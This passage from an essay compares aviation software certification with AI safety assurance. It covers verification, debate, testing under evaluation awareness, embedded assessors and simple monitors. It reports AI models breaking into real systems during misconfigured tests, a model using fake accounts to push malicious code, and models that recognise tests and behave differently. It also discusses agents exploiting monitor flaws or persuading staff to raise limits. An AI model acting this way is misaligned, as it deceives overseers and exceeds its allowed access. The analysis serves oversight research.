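However, refusing systems without proofs may mean settling for less capable ones. One way to get a provable system is to extract part of what a network has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code and verify the code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that the result may be less capable than the network. Similarly, a physicist who discovers how to steer a rocket can usually write the method as a program, but can't write one for how they recognize their mother.

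Networks trained to be easy to verify also lose ability. Ladner and colleagues report on two image classifiers trained to resist changes of up to 8/255 in every pixel value. The better-verified one labelled 57% of a standard set of small pictures correctly, and a verifier could prove that about 35% would keep their correct label under such changes. Ordinary networks label well over 90% of these pictures correctly. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) first tried to find verifiable circuits in existing transformers. When that failed, it built circuits that a solver could check. It doesn't aim to verify whole language models.

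The reply to Rice's theorem is therefore correct, but it will matter in practice only if someone builds a system that people can prove safe and would still want to use. Nobody has done this for general-purpose AI.

### Debate with a human judge

Interactive proofs let a weak verifier check claims without reading a complete proof. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed adapting them to AI by having two systems debate in front of a human judge. Suppose one system says that a 10,000-line program is safe. Its opponent says that one function leaks passwords, the first system answers that another function removes them beforehand, and they continue until they disagree about a single line, which is all the judge has to read. Irving and his co-authors showed that with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time could in theory settle any question in PSPACE, the class that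 interactive proofs cover.

Debate has also worked in experiments. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they had not read. Participants were right 60% of the time without help, and 88% of the time after reading a debate between two language models that had access to the story. The participants had one formal aid, a tool that confirmed whether a quotation came from the text.

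Because real debaters are not perfect, a dishonest one can divide a false claim into many plausible parts so that an honest opponent can't tell which parts are wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the rules to make this harder. One system, the prover, divides the claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. An honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using about as much computation as its opponent. An honest prover can always win if its argument is stable, which roughly means that small changes in the probabilities of the parts would not change the conclusion.

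This condition excludes many good arguments. Suppose an argument has 100 steps that must all be right. If every step is certain, so is the conclusion, but if each step is independently 99% likely, the conclusion is only 37% likely. An estimator that can't distinguish 99% from certainty can't judge this argument, and the new rules reject it even if it is correct. Long mathematical proofs usually have this form. A kernel can still verify them because it checks each step without estimating anything.

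Debate also assumes that the two systems are equally able and that one of them is truthful. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) says this may be unrealistic. Two copies of the same model would be equally able, but they might make the same mistakes or have the same reason to hide something. The paper therefore develops interactive proofs with a single prover for calculations that consult human judgment along the way. These proofs work if the final answer would stay the same when a small fraction of the human answers were wrong. They also work if the human answers follow a simple polynomial, like the one in the sum-check protocol, but that is unlikely.

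These methods can tolerate a few human errors, but a capable prover may be able to cause many. In the sum-check protocol, the verifier chooses its numbers at random, so the prover can't prepare for them. The verifier finishes by evaluating the polynomial, and no prover can influence the result. A debate about whether a system deceived its overseers ends with a human judgment, such as whether a reasonable reader would take "the third test passed" to mean that the other tests had passed too. A human judge has habits and blind spots, and a system trained to win debates can learn them in advance.

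## Applying process evidence and testing to a more capable system

Regulators approve most aircraft software on the basis of tests and process evidence, without a proof that it is safe. Some AI developers now argue for the safety of their own systems in a similar way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Misalignment here means goals or dispositions that conflict with what the developers intended. The argument draws on experience with earlier models, on how Anthropic trained the current ones, and on tests of their behaviour.

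These methods have a good record in aviation, but engineers have used them on a particular kind of system. Seven conditions seem to have helped:

1. People write the requirements before the code.
2. Every part of the program traces back to a requirement.
3. The program behaves the same in a test as in service.
4. Engineers know the environment it will run in.
5. Designs change slowly.
6. Similar systems have a long record in service.
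7. Reviewers understand the parts they review.

DO-178C covers requirements and traceability at length. There was little reason for it to guard against software behaving differently during a test, because a fuel computer cannot detect that it is being tested.

### Requirements without code to match

Developers of large language models write down what they want. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, which includes an instruction to behave consistently whether or not they think someone is testing them. But no programmer writes code to carry out that instruction. Training adjusts billions of weights until the model's outputs score well, and nobody can identify the weights that produce consistent behaviour, or show that any do.

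Tracing in the other direction, from the system back to its requirements, is just as difficult. An aircraft team looks for code that no requirement asked for and removes it. Language models pick up many abilities that nobody requested, and developers can't remove them by deleting lines of code.

Test coverage is also much less informative. The program that runs a neural network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so a single question to a chatbot can execute nearly every statement in the program. The team would have met the level C coverage requirement after one test and learned almost nothing, because the difference between a good answer and a bad one is in the weights.

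### How aviation regulators treat machine learning

Aviation regulators have the same problem with much smaller networks, such as one that finds the runway in a camera image. Under EASA's approach, called learning assurance, developers have to show that they found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network performs well enough on inputs it has not seen before. They trace requirements to data because they can't trace them to lines of code.

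Suppose the runway network has to work at five distances, five approach angles, five kinds of light, five kinds of weather and on five types of runway surface. That makes 3,125 combinations. The developers need training images for all of them and separate images for testing. If they test 100 images per combination and the network makes no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about one image in 100,000, provided that the test images are a fair sample of what the camera will capture. This may be good enough for a system that helps a pilot who can also look out of the window, but it is far from enough for a system whose failure would be catastrophic.

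Regulators are still working out what evidence to accept. EASA's notice *Artificial Intelligence* describes MLEAP, a two-year research project that looked for concrete ways to comply with learning assurance. In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) reports continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

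EASA groups AI applications by how much they leave to the human. Level 1 assists a person, level 2 works together with one, and level 3 is advanced automation, where the person may be elsewhere or not involved at all. EASA's first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, cover assistance and human–AI teaming, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). They set general specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act, and a three-month public consultation on them began in November 2025. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to apply these specifications to particular areas of aviation, as Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* explains. EASA (2026) still presented NPA 2025-07 as a proposal in September 2026.

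EASA also publishes technical guidance in a series of concept papers. The second covers machine learning at levels 1 and 2. EASA has since released a third for comment, which adds level 3, as well as reinforcement learning (training by reward) and symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules).

Manufacturers are also waiting for a standard that would do for machine learning roughly what DO-178C does for ordinary software. EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and its American partner SAE International calls it ARP6983. The draft covers models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. EUROCAE held a public consultation on it in August and September 2025. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's annual report that month still listed the standard as under development (EUROCAE, 2026). The draft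 leaves reinforcement learning to a separate study of the standard's gaps, which EUROCAE's *WG-114* schedules for June 2027.

A large language model would be hard to fit into this scheme. Developers usually train these models partly by reinforcement learning. Five conditions with five values each describe a runway approach fairly well, but no such list describes everything people might type into a chatbot. The training data contain trillions of words, and nobody picked them individually to represent a requirement.

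### Environment, change and record

Developers don't always know what environment a model is running in, even in their own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. In August, while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, it noticed that it had missed a set of transcripts. These included the fourth incident, which dated from January.

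AI models change much faster than aircraft. Anthropic's August report assessed Claude Mythos 5, and by mid-November people were already discussing the safety evidence for Mythos 5.2. A team that takes four months to assess a model may finish after its developer has replaced it.

Rapid change also weakens the argument from experience. In its report, Anthropic counts its experience with earlier models as evidence about the current ones. But, as Littlewood and Strigini showed, past successes add only modest confidence, and only if the new system resembles the old ones. Anthropic lists as one limitation of its argument that capabilities and dispositions might change suddenly as models get larger. If they do, the next model may not resemble the earlier ones in the ways that matter most.

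Rushby explains aviation's success by arguing that early service with a few aircraft justifies later service with many. This explanation is also less convincing for a more capable system, because his formula assumes that imperfect software has the same chance of failing on every flight. A system that waited to misbehave until it had enough authority to succeed would get through the early period without failing, so its early record would not be evidence of how it would behave later.

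### When a system can recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a system's ability to recognize that someone is testing it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Sampling relies on the sample being like the rest. A factory can test 100 light bulbs and draw conclusions about the other 10,000 because being chosen for a test doesn't change how a bulb burns. If a system can recognize tests and acts on that knowledge, testing it changes the behaviour the test was supposed to measure.

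Suppose testers put a system through 3,000 situations in which it could do something harmful, and it never does. Normally they could be 95% confident that it would cause harm in fewer than one such situation in 1,000. But suppose it recognized 90% of the tests and would have behaved well in those however it behaves in real use. Only the other 300 tests then count as evidence, and the testers can only be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100. If it recognized all of them, the tests put no upper limit on the rate. The testers usually don't know how many tests the system recognized, and the ones it fails to recognize are probably the less dramatic ones, where it had little opportunity to do harm.

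Ordinary software can also detect tests if someone programs it to. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had noticed the difference by measuring emissions during driving. An honest auditor with access to the software's source could also have found the code that detected the test and asked which requirement it served. A neural network could acquire the same behaviour in training without anyone writing it, so an auditor would have no such code to find.

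Awareness of being tested does no damage if the system behaves the same way regardless, a property called evaluation invariance. The LessWrong user cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that outsiders can't tell how close Mythos 5.2 comes to this. In 43% of Anthropic's automated audits, examining the model's internal activity linked its awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. The figure was 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether the behaviour became better or worse.

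Without such an estimate, people can disagree about what the same results mean. In a July 2026 test by AISI, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the newer models realizing they were being evaluated. More tests of the same kind can't settle this, because good results would be expected under either explanation.

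A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour in a test seriously even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation is simulated. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model has recognized the test.

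Developers can build more realistic tests, or compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in service, as the emissions researchers did. The comparison helps detect common misbehaviour, but it helps much less with misbehaviour that a system would show only in a rare situation, such as when it could disable its own monitoring, because ordinary service may not include any examples.

### Whether AI systems can do the reviewing

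Human reviewers can't keep up with the amount of material. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending one minute on each of those, and working 2,000 hours a year, would have needed about 77 years. AI systems also find software bugs that people have missed for years, and they may come to understand parts of a network that no human reviewer does.

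The main worry is that the reviewer and the system under review will make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve, and that a model acting as a judge tends to favour models similar to itself.

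Neither study measured how often a reviewer misses a fault in someone else's work, and finding such a fault is easier than answering the question alone. But they give a reason not to treat agreement between two models as two independent opinions. Järviniemi and colleagues gave another in their 2026 investigation of the AISI incident, where they found similar problems in models from other providers. A reviewer prone to the same bad reasoning about simulated people might see nothing wrong with a transcript that contains it.

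An AI reviewer is most useful when it finds something. If it reports that a model contacted a real server in a particular transcript, a person can check that transcript, so the report works like a certificate. A person can't check a report that 9.2 million transcripts contain nothing serious in the same way. People can plant known faults to see how many the reviewer catches, but this only measures its performance on the kinds of fault they thought of. Anthropic's risk report includes a review by Claude. Any specific error Claude points out in it is useful, but its approval of the rest is weak evidence because the system under review is so similar to Claude.

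### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their companies. These assessors are in some ways like the engineers who oversee aircraft software for the FAA from inside the manufacturer. Both see evidence that an outsider wouldn't and depend on the company's cooperation.

In aviation, the engineers are on the manufacturer's payroll but apply the regulator's published rules, and the manufacturer can't sell the aircraft without a certificate. AI assessors work for outside organizations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic gives a team from METR access similar to an employee's and can't veto the team's reports. The update compares this arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners in large banks, but those examiners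 have a regulator's powers, whereas METR can mainly just publish what it finds.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was redacted. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, much as airline passengers trust the FAA's.

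OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has six people there for four months. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has agreed to a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the lab's access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

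Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. This is a serious restriction. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise inside the company, often long before a release. For example, a misaligned model might tamper with its successor's training.

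In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

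AI's lack of standards is probably the biggest difference from aviation, where an FAA-approved engineer can check whether a manufacturer has met a particular objective. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes, as a partial substitute, that assessors try to confirm or refute specific safety claims by the developer. This would give them something definite to check, but the developer would still choose the claims. However, assessors of AI can tell the public what they found and what the company kept from them, which aviation's engineers normally don't do. Boeing's concealment of information about MCAS suggests that such disclosure is very valuable.

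### What a simple monitor could still guarantee

A monitor can enforce a limit on a system even if nobody understands how the system works. Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. A small program between the agent and the bank rejects any payment to an account that isn't on an approved list, and any payment that would bring the day's total above $1,000. If the program is correct and the agent has no other way to reach the bank, the company can't lose more than $1,000 a day through these payments, whatever the agent's goals are. The monitor can also usually just stop an office agent, which is harder to do with a computer in flight.

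At the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, one could multiply the two systems' probabilities because they were unrelated. That may not hold for a capable agent, which might look for flaws in its monitor and misbehave only if it finds one. People should therefore assume that it will use any flaw that exists, which leaves only the probability that the monitor is imperfect. With the figures from the earlier example, the limit is one in 100 instead of one in 100,000.

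"Imperfect" has to include mistakes people make when installing the monitor. In Anthropic's four incidents, the barrier between Claude and the internet was missing, even though it was a simple idea.

The payment monitor can't check whether the agent paid the right supplier for the right reason. It can't detect a false invoice, or that the agent has persuaded the finance director to raise the limit. A monitor can check an amount or an address because people can define those exactly. If the agent's job is to give advice, write software or do research, most of the possible harm is in the content, and a monitor that judges content has to be nearly as sophisticated as the agent. AISI describes using one frontier AI agent to monitor another as typical. This can catch a lot, but such a monitor will be imperfect and may share the agent's mistakes.

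### Narrow systems with limited authority

The runway network meets many more of the conditions than a chatbot does. Its developers can specify beforehand what it must find and in which operating conditions, and trace each of those to data. Once they freeze the weights, every aircraft runs the same version, so hours in service build a record of that version. Nothing in its training rewards it for distinguishing a test from a flight. It may do worse on real images than on simulated ones, but this is an ordinary error that test flights will reveal. Reviewers still can't read the weights, although formal verification may be feasible for a network this small. If the network only draws an outline on a screen, the pilot can ignore the outline when it is visibly in the wrong place.

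Developers could give a general-purpose model some of the same advantages by restricting how people use it. A hospital might use one frozen version to suggest which scans a radiologist should read first. The radiologist still reads every scan, and a simple program ensures that none waits longer than a day. The hospital knows the task and the longest possible delay, and it can compare the model's order with the radiologist's findings every month. It doesn't need to know the model's other capabilities as long as the model has no way to use them.

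This is a realistic way to use systems that nobody fully understands, and a good deal of useful work fits within such limits. But people want a more capable system largely for work outside them, where they can't list the situations in advance or judge the result themselves. Suppose the hospital is pleased with the first year and lets the model decide which scans need no radiologist. The weights haven't changed, but a person looked at every scan that year, so the year's record is much weaker evidence about how the model will do in the new job.
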